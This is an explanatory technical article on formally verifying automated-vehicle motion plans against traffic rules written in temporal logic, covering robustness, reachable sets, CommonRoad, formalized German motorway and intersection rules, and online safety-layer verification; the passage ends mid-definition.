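# Formal verification of motion plans against machine-readable traffic rules

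## Background: motion plans, traffic rules and formal proof

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written requirement, using mathematics that a computer can carry out or check. Engineers first used it on digital circuits and computer programs. In automated driving, they often use it to check the motion plan, or trajectory, which gives the car's planned positions and speeds over the next few seconds. The car makes a plan, drives the first part of it, and then makes another. Each plan is short and definite, so a computer can check it before the car drives it. Someone must first write down, in machine-readable form, what the plan has to satisfy and what other road users might do in the meantime.

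Traffic law is not written as precise, machine-readable rules. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues) attributes its vagueness to the courts' need to decide cases on incomplete evidence. An automated car records the scene around it, so its rules can be exact. In existing cars, many of the rules are implicit in scattered parts of the software. *No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should state them explicitly in one place and use formal methods to ensure that the car obeys them.

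### What a planner does

The ego vehicle is the automated car whose plan is being checked. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design of its software as a chain of four modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and velocities, and marks the drivable area. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over several seconds. Planning computes a trajectory for the ego vehicle, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking.

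In *CommonRoad*, Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger state the planning step as an optimisation problem. The planner starts from the car's present state and searches for the steering and acceleration inputs with the lowest cost, which is a weighted sum of terms such as travel time, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and steering effort. A candidate has to obey a model of the vehicle's dynamics, keep the car's body on free road surface at every moment, respect constraints such as speed limits, and end in a goal region. The free surface depends on how other road users are predicted to move. If the prediction module supplies one likely path per road user, the plan avoids only those paths. The search starts again when new measurements arrive. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) note in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* that FrenetiX, an open-source planner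 common in this research, computes a new trajectory in every control cycle even when the old one would do.

An end-to-end network replaces the chain of modules with one trained system that turns sensor data into a motion plan or control commands. This is meant to avoid problems that arise where modules connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with planning, while the planner works from a delayed, simplified summary that omits some of the sensor data. End-to-end training optimises the whole system for the final driving behaviour. However, people find the resulting system hard to interpret, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026).

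The two designs overlap, since many current end-to-end systems still contain recognisable object detections, maps and forecasts. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end when its developers train these parts jointly for the planning task. Some networks produce a full trajectory that a checker can examine, but others produce only steering and throttle values, which contain no plan of future motion to check.

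### Testing, monitoring and verification

Testing runs the car through chosen situations, on the road or in simulation, and is good at finding failures. But a clean record covers only those situations. Cavaleri and colleagues show how easily a test can miss a failure. In one of their scenarios, an automated car avoids a pre-programmed vehicle, but when automated cars take both roles, with the same starting points and destinations, they collide.

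Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, cite an older estimate that a car needs 440 million test kilometres to show with 95% confidence that it outperforms human drivers. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving, and testing would have to restart after each major software change. They also estimate that there are 10^82 distinct traffic situations, by allowing 20 values for each of 63 variables. Most of these situations are nearly identical to others in the count, but there are still far too many to enumerate. The mileage figure is the weaker argument against relying on testing, because large fleets accumulate distance quickly.

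Runtime monitoring checks a single execution, recorded or still under way, against a formal rule. The verdict is exact for that execution. Maierhofer and colleagues monitored recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles this way. A monitor can also check a plan that the car has not yet driven, given a forecast of the other vehicles' motion, but the verdict then applies only to that forecast.

Verification covers every execution that a model allows. Engineers can do it offline, before the car goes on the road, and this works well for narrow tasks. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) reviews proofs of safe vehicle following that go back to the 1990s, some done by hand and some with theorem provers (programs that check each step of a proof). Such proofs can hold for any number of vehicles, but they depend on assumptions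 fixed in advance, such as the vehicle ahead staying in its lane. If that vehicle swerves instead, it may reveal a stationary car too close to brake for. According to the survey, offline methods are infeasible for fully autonomous driving as a whole because nobody can list all the situations beforehand.

Online verification still covers all cases, but it checks only whether a particular plan, starting from the car's current situation, can lead to a collision in the next few seconds. The check is repeated for each new plan. The goal is usually legal safety, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines as never causing an accident while others behave in any way the traffic rules permit. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated the approach in test drives at Carnegie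 Mellon University. Their guarantee covers only the uncertainties and behaviours in the model, so it does not apply when a sensor error is larger than the modelled one.

Up to 2023, research on formal proof and research on traffic rules had developed largely separately. Every verification method in the survey by Mehdipour and colleagues proved the simplest type of property, that some undesired event never happens. Researchers had written rules with deadlines and exceptions as formulas and built monitors for them, but Mehdipour and colleagues judged that methods for proving compliance with such rules over all possible futures were still at an early stage.

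### One traffic rule in temporal logic

Take the sentence "after a cut-in, the car restores its gap within 3 seconds", a simplified piece of the German safe-distance rule. To formalize it, one first chooses predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the scene at one moment. Here *cut_in* is true while another vehicle is pushing into the lane just ahead of the ego vehicle, and *safe_gap* is true when the distance to the vehicle ahead exceeds the safe distance. The ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" combine predicates at a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators that reach across time:

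- **Always** (G, for "globally"): G φ is true now if φ holds at every moment from now on.
- **Eventually** (F): F φ is true if φ holds now or at some later moment.
- **Once** (O): O φ is true if φ holds now or held at some earlier moment.
- **Since** (S): φ S ψ is true if ψ held at some moment up to now and φ has held from then until now. "The car has not braked hard since the cut-in" has this shape.

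An interval in seconds restricts the moments that count. F[0,3] looks at most three seconds ahead and O[0,3] at most three seconds back. The sentence about the cut-in then becomes

G( cut_in → F[0,3] safe_gap ),

or: at all times, if a cut-in is happening, the gap will be safe at some moment in the next three seconds. A second candidate looks backwards:

G( ¬O[0,3] cut_in → safe_gap ),

or: at all times, unless there has been a cut-in during the last three seconds, the gap is safe.

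These two formulas mean different things, although they look similar. The first applies only after another car cuts in, and a car satisfies it even if its gap becomes safe for just an instant and then shrinks again. The second requires the car to keep a safe distance at all times, except for three seconds after each cut-in. Maierhofer and colleagues use the second, backward-looking form, which is closer to what a driving instructor would mean.

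Three logics dominate this work. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has temporal operators but no time intervals, so only the order of events matters. If an LTL rule says the gap must eventually be safe after a cut-in, a car that restores it ten minutes later complies. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds the intervals. Signal temporal logic (STL) also has them, but requires every predicate to be an inequality over measured quantities, such as "distance minus safe distance is greater than zero". Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, name this as the only difference between STL and MTL. Textbook LTL describes executions that never end, whereas a motion plan ends after a few seconds, so whoever writes the checker has to decide how to treat a time window that extends past the end of the plan.

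### Robustness: by how much a plan keeps a rule

An STL formula can be given a number, its robustness, which is positive when the plan satisfies the formula and negative when the plan violates it. Lin and colleagues give the standard rules for computing it. The robustness of a predicate is the quantity that has to exceed zero. "Not" flips the sign, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller. "Eventually" and "once" take the maximum over their time window, and "always" takes the minimum. For φ S ψ, each past moment in the window gets the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value from then until now, and the robustness is the largest of these results. "If a then b" means "not a, or b", so its robustness is the larger of b's robustness and the negative of a's.

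In this example, a plan has four steps, one second apart. Another vehicle cuts in at the first step, and the planner brakes gently. *cut_in* has the value +1 when true and −1 when false, and the value of *safe_gap* is the actual distance minus the safe distance, in metres. Windows stop at the end of the plan.

| Time | cut_in | safe_gap | F[0,3] safe_gap | cut_in → F[0,3] safe_gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
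| 0 s | +1 | −6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 s | −1 | −4 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 2 s | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 3 s | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

The fourth column holds the largest gap value from each moment to the end of the plan, and the last column holds the larger of that value and the negated *cut_in* value. "Always" takes the minimum of the last column, which is −0.5, so the plan breaks the rule by half a metre. With firmer braking, the gap values might be −6, −2, +1 and +4. Every entry in the last column would then be +4, and so would the robustness.

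Unlike a plain verdict of "violated", a value of −0.5 gives a planner a direction for improvement, because an optimiser can work to raise it. However, the value can depend on how each predicate is scaled. If the gentle plan had ended 3 metres short, the first entry in the last column would have been −1, the larger of −1 and −3. That −1 comes from the arbitrary scale of *cut_in* and is not a distance in metres. Anyone who mixes predicates has to put them on a common scale, which can take a lot of manual tuning.

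### Reachable sets

Robustness describes one plan against one forecast of how other road users will move. Verification methods compute with sets to cover all forecasts at once. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) defines the reachable set as all states a system can reach by a given time from any possible starting state under any admissible input. For another car, the starting states reflect measurement error, and the inputs are all the ways its driver might steer, accelerate or brake. For the ego vehicle, the set surrounds the plan and allows for the controller's errors in following it.

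For many kinds of system, no algorithm can compute this set exactly, so programs compute an over-approximation, a set of simpler shape that is certain to contain the true one. If the over-approximated sets of two vehicles do not overlap, the true sets cannot overlap either, so no permitted combination of behaviours puts the two vehicles in the same place. This proves that the vehicles cannot collide during the plan, as long as the check covers every moment of it and the real vehicles stay within the modelled limits.

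An overlap proves nothing, for two reasons that a small calculation can illustrate. A car ahead drives at 20 m/s, with its rear bumper 30 metres from the ego vehicle's front bumper. It can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², the limit for vehicles in the experiments of Pek and colleagues. The ego vehicle plans to hold 25 m/s and stays within a metre of its plan. After two seconds, the car's rear bumper is between 54 and 86 metres from where the ego vehicle's front bumper started, and the ego vehicle's front bumper is between 49 and 51 metres from that point. The sets of positions the two vehicles could occupy have not touched up to then, so the first two seconds are safe.

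Suppose the program had rounded the braking limit up to 10 m/s² as a precaution. The rear bumper could then be as near as 50 metres, the sets would overlap, and the program would reject a plan that is safe for those two seconds. At 2.5 seconds the sets overlap even with the correct limit, because the car ahead may have stopped at 55 metres and the ego vehicle would be past 61. A collision is possible in this case, but only if the other driver brakes hard and the ego vehicle continues without reacting. The sets also grow with every further second, and for a long plan they can cover the entire road.

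### CommonRoad

Much of the research in this field uses CommonRoad, an open platform from the Technical University of Munich. Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger built it because papers on motion planning rarely had room for all the details needed to repeat an experiment. A short identifier such as PM2:JB1:OV001 specifies the vehicle model, the cost function and the scenario. The vehicle models range from a single point with limited acceleration to a multi-body model with 29 state variables. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, and the developers made others by hand because most recorded traffic is not dangerous.

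A scenario contains a road network, static and moving obstacles, and one or more planning problems, each with a starting state and a goal. The road network consists of lanelets, short pieces of lane with a left and a right boundary. Each lanelet is linked to its neighbours, so a program can join lanelets into lanes and check whether two vehicles are in the same lane, which is necessary for applying a rule about following distance. Other groups have built on the platform's tools. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) uses its drivability checker to detect when a human driver in a simulator collides or leaves the road, and *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) generates CommonRoad scenarios and uses FrenetiX to drive through them.

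### When a trained network makes the plan

The argument from non-overlapping sets does not depend on how the plan was produced. Pek and colleagues place their checker between the planner and the controller, where it needs only the planned trajectory and the detected obstacles. They conclude that the planner can be anything, including a machine-learning system that nobody could certify on its own.

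The conclusion follows for the trajectory, but whether it holds on the road also depends on the obstacle list. In a modular car, a separate perception module produces that list, while an end-to-end network may not produce one at all. If it does, the list and the plan come from the same training, so a cyclist missing from one may be missing from the other. The sets can then be disjoint even though there is a cyclist on the road. Researchers disagree about whether a proof about plans still holds for the real car when a trained network makes the plans, and about how much of the car must stay outside that network for the proof to hold.

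## Writing traffic law as logic: the German rules in CommonRoad

Proving that a plan is legal requires a written statement of the law, whether a hand-written program or a trained network made the plan. Althoff and colleagues base their case for explicit rules on the operator's responsibility. If an automated car causes a crash by breaking a traffic rule, the operator has to answer for it, and each such crash erodes public trust in automated cars. But the operator fully controls whether the car complies, except where other road users break the rules, and can therefore avoid liability claims by ensuring compliance. Althoff and colleagues conclude that traffic rules should constrain the whole design.

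If the rule on following distance is left implicit, a car's software might contain it only as a minimum gap in the controller, a penalty for closeness in the planner's cost function and, if the planner is learned, habits picked up from its training data. Nobody could then look up what distance the car is supposed to keep, and a lawyer would have no written rule to approve. A formula puts the rule in one place, where engineers can change it when the law changes. They can apply it to any planner, because it refers only to how vehicles move. They can also use it to monitor recorded drives and, with a program like that of Lin and colleagues, to repair plans that break the rule.

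This is a good argument for having explicit rules, but it assumes that somebody can write them correctly.

### From statute to formula

In 2020, Maierhofer and colleagues published their rules for German motorways, which they call interstates. They work in four steps, all of which they apply to their safe-distance rule, R_G1.

Maierhofer and colleagues first extract the rule from its legal sources. Section 4(1) of the StVO, the German Road Traffic Regulation, generally requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. The German accident insurer BGN's advice to drivers describes this as not very specific. The Vienna Convention, the 1968 treaty behind many national traffic codes, is less concrete than national law. They therefore also used court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. They did this by hand, whereas *Towards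 Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a pipeline in which large language models derive driving requirements directly from the legal text.

Next they write the rule in ordinary language so that lawyers can check that it agrees with the rule for human drivers. Section 4(1) also forbids braking hard without a compelling reason, so a single paragraph of law becomes two rules. One of them, R_G1, requires the ego vehicle to keep far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one or several of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in, the ego vehicle must restore that distance within a fixed time after the cut-in begins.

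The third step is to define the predicates. Two vehicles are in the same lane if their bodies touch a common lane, so a car straddling a line is in both lanes. A vehicle is in front if its rear bumper is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies the ego vehicle's lane and at least one other, and is heading towards the ego vehicle's lane. Other rules can reuse these definitions.

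Finally, they combine the predicates into a formula in metric temporal logic, with *o* standing for the other vehicle:

G( in_same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front_of(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P ¬cut_in(o, ego) ) → keeps_safe_distance(ego, o) )

The operator P, "previously", refers to the time step before. The inner bracket is true only when a cut-in is happening now and was not happening one step ago, which is the moment it begins. Without P, the three-second grace period would restart at every step of the cut-in, and a vehicle that drifted across the line for ten seconds would suspend the rule for thirteen. Because the grace period starts only once, it can run out during a slow cut-in before the other vehicle is fully in the lane. The monitor evaluates the formula separately for each vehicle within sensor range.

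### How far is a safe distance?

The physics is in the last predicate. The gap has to exceed

d_safe = v_ego² / (2 b_ego) − v_o² / (2 b_o) + v_ego · t_d,

where v is a vehicle's speed, b is the hardest it can brake, and t_d is the ego vehicle's reaction time. A vehicle needs v²/(2b) metres to brake to a standstill, so the formula takes the ego vehicle's braking distance, subtracts that of the vehicle ahead, and adds the distance the ego vehicle covers before it reacts.

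The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop. This is sufficient under full braking because Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the vehicle ahead can brake harder. Once the ego vehicle starts to close in, it continues to do so until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the beginning or at the end. If the ego vehicle could brake harder than the vehicle ahead, the two might collide before stopping, and the formula would miss it.

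If both cars drive at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the paper's braking limits of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the other give braking distances of 65.2 and 62.1 metres, a difference of 3.1 metres. The ego vehicle travels another 10.8 metres during the paper's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, so the safe distance is about 14 metres, or roughly three car lengths. With a reaction time of one second, it is about 39 metres.

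The distance also depends on the braking limits, and rises from 14 metres to 30 if the ego vehicle can brake at only 8 m/s² while the car ahead can still brake at 10.5 m/s². The chosen values are optimistic for an ordinary car. They imply that it can stop from 100 km/h within 47 metres, including reaction time, whereas BGN gives 80 metres for an emergency stop on a dry road with the best tyres.

German drivers use a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 65 metres at 130 km/h. The federal justice ministry's schedule of fines sets penalties in tenths of that distance. The table compares the formula with these distances.

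| Gap at 130 km/h | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 65 m | half the speedometer reading |
| 39 m | R_G1 with a reaction time of 1 s |
| below 32.5 m | €75 fine |
| below 26 m | €100 fine |
| below 19.5 m | €160 fine and a one-month driving ban |
| 14 m | R_G1 with a reaction time of 0.3 s |
| below 13 m | €240 fine and a two-month driving ban |

A car that follows at just over 14 metres satisfies R_G1, but a human driver at that distance would lose their licence for a month. Both standards have some basis in law. Section 4(1) requires a gap long enough to stop in, and a car that starts braking after 0.3 seconds can stop. The table of fines uses fixed thresholds for human drivers and begins at gaps below 32.5 metres. The formula would need a reaction time of about 0.8 seconds to require that much. A separate entry in the schedule sets a €35 fine for longer gaps that are still too short. An engineer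 who noticed the conflict could easily require the larger of the two distances.

The fines depend only on the follower's speed, but the formula also depends on the speed of the vehicle ahead. For a car driving at 130 km/h behind a lorry at 80 km/h, R_G1 requires a gap of about 53 metres. If the ego vehicle drives at 100 km/h and a car at 130 km/h moves in ahead of it, the formula gives a negative number, so any gap is enough. German law also sets a minimum gap of 50 metres for lorries over 3.5 tonnes driving faster than 50 km/h on motorways, but that rule is in section 4(3), and R_G1 covers only section 4(1).

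The evidence against a human driver also differs from a monitor's record. According to the legal publisher Haufe's *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, one method is to film traffic from a bridge and calculate the gap from the time between two vehicles and the measured speed. A monitor for R_G1 checks the gap at every time step, and a single step below the safe distance breaks the rule, except in the three seconds after a cut-in.

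### The other motorway rules, and how human drivers did

The paper contains nine rules. The four R_G rules apply on any road, and the five R_I rules apply only on motorways. Maierhofer and colleagues checked all except R_I5 on highD, a dataset of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds.

| Rule | Requirement | Thresholds in the test | Vehicles complying |
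|---|---|---|---|
| R_G1 | Keep a safe distance | reaction time 0.3 s, 3 s after a cut-in | 62.92% |
| R_G2 | Do not brake abruptly without reason | braking harder than 2 m/s², or by that much more than the vehicle ahead | 94.93% |
| R_G3 | Keep to the speed limits | posted limits; 80 km/h for lorries | 77.92% |
| R_G4 | Do not impede traffic, unless stuck behind a slow vehicle | 54 km/h below the highest permitted or suggested speed | 99.79% |
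| R_I1 | Do not stop, except in congestion or behind a standing vehicle | congestion: three vehicles ahead at 10 km/h or less | 100% |
| R_I2 | Do not drive faster than a vehicle alongside on the left | less than 20 km/h faster when passing a queue | 99.17% |
| R_I3 | Do not reverse or make a U-turn | more than 90° from the lane's direction | 100% |
| R_I4 | Leave an emergency lane in slow traffic | slow traffic: three vehicles ahead at 30 km/h or less | 100% |
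| R_I5 | Do not move into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to enter from a ramp | none | not evaluated |
| All evaluated rules | | | 36.56% |

The table omits parts of some rules. R_G3 combines four speed limits: the posted limit, the limit for the type of vehicle, a speed from which the car can stop within its field of view, and a speed from which it can slow gently to a lower limit ahead. R_I2 also permits passing on the right across a broad lane marking, or from an access ramp when traffic on the main carriageway is flowing. R_I4 requires vehicles in the leftmost lane to keep to its left edge and all others to keep to the right.

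R_I5 depends on the future because it counts a vehicle as about to enter if that vehicle enters later. A monitor can check this in a recording, but a car checking its own plan needs a forecast. The highD recordings have no access ramps, so Maierhofer and colleagues tried the rule on a CommonRoad scenario, where one vehicle broke it and two obeyed it.

These figures depend heavily on the thresholds, which the researchers chose. Hardly anyone broke R_G4, but it allows a car to drive at 80 km/h on an empty motorway with no speed limit. A lorry driving at 81 km/h breaks R_G3. The schedule of fines includes hard braking without a compelling reason but doesn't give a number for "hard", so the researchers chose the 2 m/s² in R_G2, which is a fifth of full braking in their model. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), a parallel attempt in LTL, has the same problem with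 the duty to keep right, which has an exception for dense traffic but no usable value for density.

The result for R_G1 is striking because its threshold is lenient. Even fewer drivers would have complied if the rule had assumed a human reaction time of one second. At equal speeds the rule requires only a very short gap, so many violations probably come from drivers closing in on slower traffic, for instance before pulling out to overtake. Some may be artefacts, because the monitor could not detect a cut-in that happened just before a recording started and so allowed no grace period.

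The paper does not discuss how many vehicles broke more than one rule, but its figures imply that almost none did. The separate violation rates add up to 65.3%, so if no vehicle had broken more than one rule, 34.7% would have kept them all. The actual share was only slightly higher, at 36.56%. The drivers who followed too closely were therefore mostly not the ones who were speeding, perhaps because the tailgaters were stuck in traffic and the speeders had a free road.

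The three scores of 100% are weak evidence because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned round or reversed, and none failed to form an emergency lane. The scores show that the monitor raised no false alarms, but not whether it would catch a real violation of these rules.

The figures support using explicit rules with learned planners. A planner trained to imitate these drivers would learn from a group in which nearly two-thirds broke at least one rule within seconds. It may still drive well, but nobody could infer from its training that it obeys the law.

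### Who goes first at an intersection

Motorways are the easy case because they have no crossing traffic and only one direction of travel. In Germany in 2019, mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents, and a further 18.9% happened while drivers were turning, reversing or entering traffic. Not keeping enough distance caused 16.1%. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) cites these figures as the reason for extending the rules to intersections.

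They turn right of way into a comparison of numbers. Each traffic sign has a priority value for turning left, going straight on and turning right, and the vehicle with the higher value goes first. The main values are:

| Sign facing the vehicle | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Priority road that bends left | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| No sign, or "right before left" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
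| Give way | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green arrow for turning right on red | – | – | 0 |

A car going straight on a priority road has a priority value of 5 and goes before a car at a give-way sign, which has a value of 2. The values differ by direction because a priority road can bend, and a driver who leaves it ranks below one who follows it. When a vehicle faces several signs, a separate index determines which one applies, so the small sign showing the bend overrides the general priority sign above it.

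Five rules use these values or the traffic lights:

- **R-IN1:** at a stop sign, the car must stand still before the line for three seconds.
- **R-IN2:** the car must not cross a red light, or a yellow one if it can stop by braking at no more than 4 m/s².
- **R-IN3:** between vehicles with equal values and crossing paths, the one on the left yields, unless traffic lights control the intersection.
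- **R-IN4:** the car must yield to a vehicle with a higher value.
- **R-IN5:** a car turning left must yield to oncoming traffic unless its own value is higher.

"Yield" here means entering only if this does not endanger the other vehicle, and the researchers also had to define "endanger". They cite the StVO, a commentary and a decision of the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig, and set conditions for the area where the two paths cross. While the ego vehicle is in that area, the other vehicle must not have to brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres behind it, and must not arrive within the next second. After the other vehicle has left, the ego vehicle must wait half a second before entering.

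Assigning numbers like these can unintentionally decide legal questions. Suppose a car at a give-way sign wants to turn left, and an oncoming car at a stop sign wants to go straight on. The left-turning car has a 2 and the oncoming car a 1, so R-IN5 does not require the left-turning car to yield. But as quoted in the paper, the give-way sign requires drivers to give way and the stop sign requires them to stop and give way, and neither text ranks one sign above the other.

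The rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and signals given by police officers. They also omit congestion, waiting inside the intersection and behaviour on the approach. They assume that the ego vehicle can see the whole intersection, so they don't cover cases where a parked van hides an approaching car. The paper attributes the gaps to limited space and leaves pedestrians and cyclists to future work, but both matter a great deal in towns. Under the schedule of fines, endangering a pedestrian while turning carries a €140 fine and a one-month driving ban, and none of the five rules would detect it.

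Maierhofer and colleagues tested the rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. At two sign-controlled intersections from inD, another set of recordings of German traffic, almost all vehicles gave way correctly. About 90% complied with the stop-sign rule, but that figure includes vehicles that never passed a stop sign. These were the majority, so more than one in five of the vehicles that did pass one broke the rule. Many rolled slowly over the line, and some stopped on it or just beyond it. The rule also requires drivers to stop within one metre of the line, so a driver who stops a metre and a half before it and then drives on breaks the rule.

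The recordings did not test the traffic-light rule, so the researchers simulated traffic lights with randomly behaving vehicles. About 18% of those vehicles broke the rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. The researchers also built small scenarios by hand for every rule, with the correct verdict known beforehand. In one, a car coming from the right fails to give way to a car from the left that has priority, and the monitor reports a violation of R-IN4.

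### Formulas can be wrong too

The 2020 definition of unnecessary braking shows why such tests are necessary. In words, it is clear enough. With no vehicle ahead, braking harder than 2 m/s² is unnecessary. With a vehicle ahead at a safe distance, braking by more than 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle is unnecessary. If the gap is already too short, the car may brake as hard as it likes. The printed definition has this form:

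unnecessary_braking ⇔ ( acceleration < 0 → abrupt_without_reason )

The arrow is the mistake, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A car at constant speed has zero acceleration, so the condition on the left is false and the whole statement is true. Taken literally, the formula classifies a car that is not braking as braking unnecessarily. R_G2 forbids unnecessary braking at every moment, so only a vehicle that slowed gently throughout its recording could comply. Since 94.93% of vehicles did comply, the software must have evaluated a different formula, probably one with "and" in place of the arrow.

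Even with that correction, the definition is flawed because it applies to any vehicle ahead in the lane, not only the nearest. Suppose the car directly in front brakes hard and the gap becomes too short, so the ego vehicle rightly brakes hard too. A third car, 100 metres further on, continues at a steady speed. The ego vehicle is at a safe distance from that third car and is braking much harder than it, so the printed definition classifies the braking as unnecessary, although the verbal version would not.

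The yellow-light rule of 2022 has a subtler problem, because its formula applies only as long as the car has been able to stop at every moment since the light turned yellow. Suppose the light turns yellow when a car is 40 metres from the line at 50 km/h. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs about 24 metres, so it can stop easily. If the driver ignores the light, within two seconds the car is too close to stop. From then on the condition is false, so the rule no longer applies and the car crosses on yellow without a violation. To catch this, the formula would have to record whether the car could stop when the light changed.

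An error in a printed formula may do no harm if the code is right. But lawyers and other researchers read the formula, so if the code differs from it, they have approved a rule that the car does not use. Testing on recorded traffic would reveal the braking error immediately, since nearly every vehicle would fail. It is less likely to reveal the yellow-light error, which causes violations to go undetected. To find that error, someone has to build a scenario in which a car plainly runs the light.

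A theorem prover can ensure that code matches the formula it implements. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) state the rules abstractly, replace vague terms such as "safe distance" with concrete definitions in verified steps, and generate the monitoring code from the result. Lawyers still have to judge whether the abstract rules match the law.

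## Checking every plan before the car drives it

A formula such as R_G1 restricts the ego vehicle. Online verification also uses traffic rules to limit which movements of other road users a plan has to allow for. Pek and colleagues designed their checker this way, and want a car's safety to depend on the checker rather than the planner. The checker, or safety layer, forwards a plan only after proving it safe, and otherwise supplies a safe plan of its own.

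They argue for the layer largely because it would simplify certification. Its prototypes had only a few thousand lines of code, so a company could use formal tools to prove that the code meets its specification. If the layer stops every unsafe plan, developers can keep changing the planner without certifying it under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles.

Checking every plan reduces how many parts of the car have to be trustworthy, but the obstacle list, the map, the controller, the brakes and the steering still do. A checker can also do more than prevent collisions. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a "Supervisor" that monitors many features contributing to safe operation, and illustrates it on the planner of an autonomous race car.

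### Why the goal is legal safety

No planner can rule out every collision. Althoff and Dolan give the example of a car in a traffic jam, which has nowhere to go if someone drives into it from behind. A car that had to allow for everything physically possible could hardly drive at all. In their tests, other vehicles can accelerate at up to 7 m/s² in any direction. At that rate, an oncoming car could move 3.5 metres sideways, about the width of a lane, in one second, so nobody could prove passing it safe on an ordinary two-way road.

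Legal safety is a weaker requirement because the prediction can leave out illegal behaviour, such as the oncoming driver's swerve. If the sensors show that a driver has broken a rule, the software stops assuming that the driver will follow that rule, so the predicted area the driver might reach grows. The ego vehicle still tries to avoid a collision, but it may no longer have a plan that is certain to do so.

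Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, maintain that if a collision happens despite verification, one can verifiably argue that somebody else broke the rules. This follows only if the modelled rules match the law and the sensors and vehicles were within their modelled limits at the time.

Legal safety also concerns only collisions. A car that speeds along an empty motorway breaks R_G3 without endangering anyone in the model, so a plan proven legally safe still needs to be checked against the other formulas.

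### One planning cycle

Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, describes the procedure in detail. Each cycle settles what the car will do from some future moment on, called t_c here. Until then, the car drives a plan that the layer has already verified. The cycle has five steps:

1. The layer receives an intended trajectory from the planner, starting at t_c. Planners usually allow only for the most likely motion of other road users.
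2. A set-based prediction encloses everything the other road users can legally do, given the errors in measuring their positions and speeds. The result is the area that each of them could occupy during each short interval of time.
3. The layer compares these areas with the space the ego vehicle would occupy. It looks for the last moment on the intended trajectory from which a safe way out is certain to exist, which Pek calls the time-to-react. The trajectory up to that moment is its safe part.
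4. The layer computes a fail-safe trajectory that branches off at the time-to-react. This fallback plan avoids all the predicted areas and ends in a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still outside an intersection.
5. If the layer finishes before t_c, it stores the safe part and the fail-safe trajectory in memory, and the car drives this new plan. If any step fails or takes too long, the memory stays as it was, and the car continues with the last verified plan, including its fail-safe trajectory.

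The comparison has to cover whole time intervals, because a collision can happen between two checked instants. Suppose two cars, each five metres long, approach each other head-on, each at 25 m/s. If a simulation let them pass through each other, their outlines would overlap for only 0.2 seconds, so a program that compared positions every 0.25 seconds could miss the crash. Pek and colleagues therefore compare all the positions the vehicles could occupy during an interval. Althoff and Dolan used intervals of 0.01 seconds.

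The layer only has to verify the intended trajectory until the next cycle, as long as the car also has a fail-safe trajectory. A plan lasting several seconds often runs into one of the predicted areas, which grow over time, but new measurements make the prediction more precise by the next cycle. The fail-safe trajectory starts as late as possible so that the layer does not intervene early, and in most cycles a new plan replaces it before the car reaches it.

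In one of Pek's scenarios, recorded in dense traffic in Munich, the ego vehicle intends to move into the left lane in front of a vehicle approaching from behind. That vehicle does not yet have to keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle and may accelerate up to the speed limit, in which case the lane change would cause a collision. The layer approves only the start of the manoeuvre, with a fail-safe trajectory that swerves back into the right lane, where any vehicle behind it must keep a safe distance. In the next cycle, 0.6 seconds later, the gap is still large enough, and the ego vehicle completes the lane change without using a fail-safe trajectory. A checker that required proof of the entire manoeuvre at the outset would have kept the ego vehicle in the right lane.

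### States that stay safe

Pek's fail-safe trajectories typically last five seconds, and a car that is safe for five seconds may still hit something in the sixth. The trajectory therefore has to end in an invariably safe state. Pek and Althoff define the set of these states at time t as

S(t) = { x ∈ Free(t) : for all t′ > t, χ(t′, x, Φ) ∈ Free(t′) },

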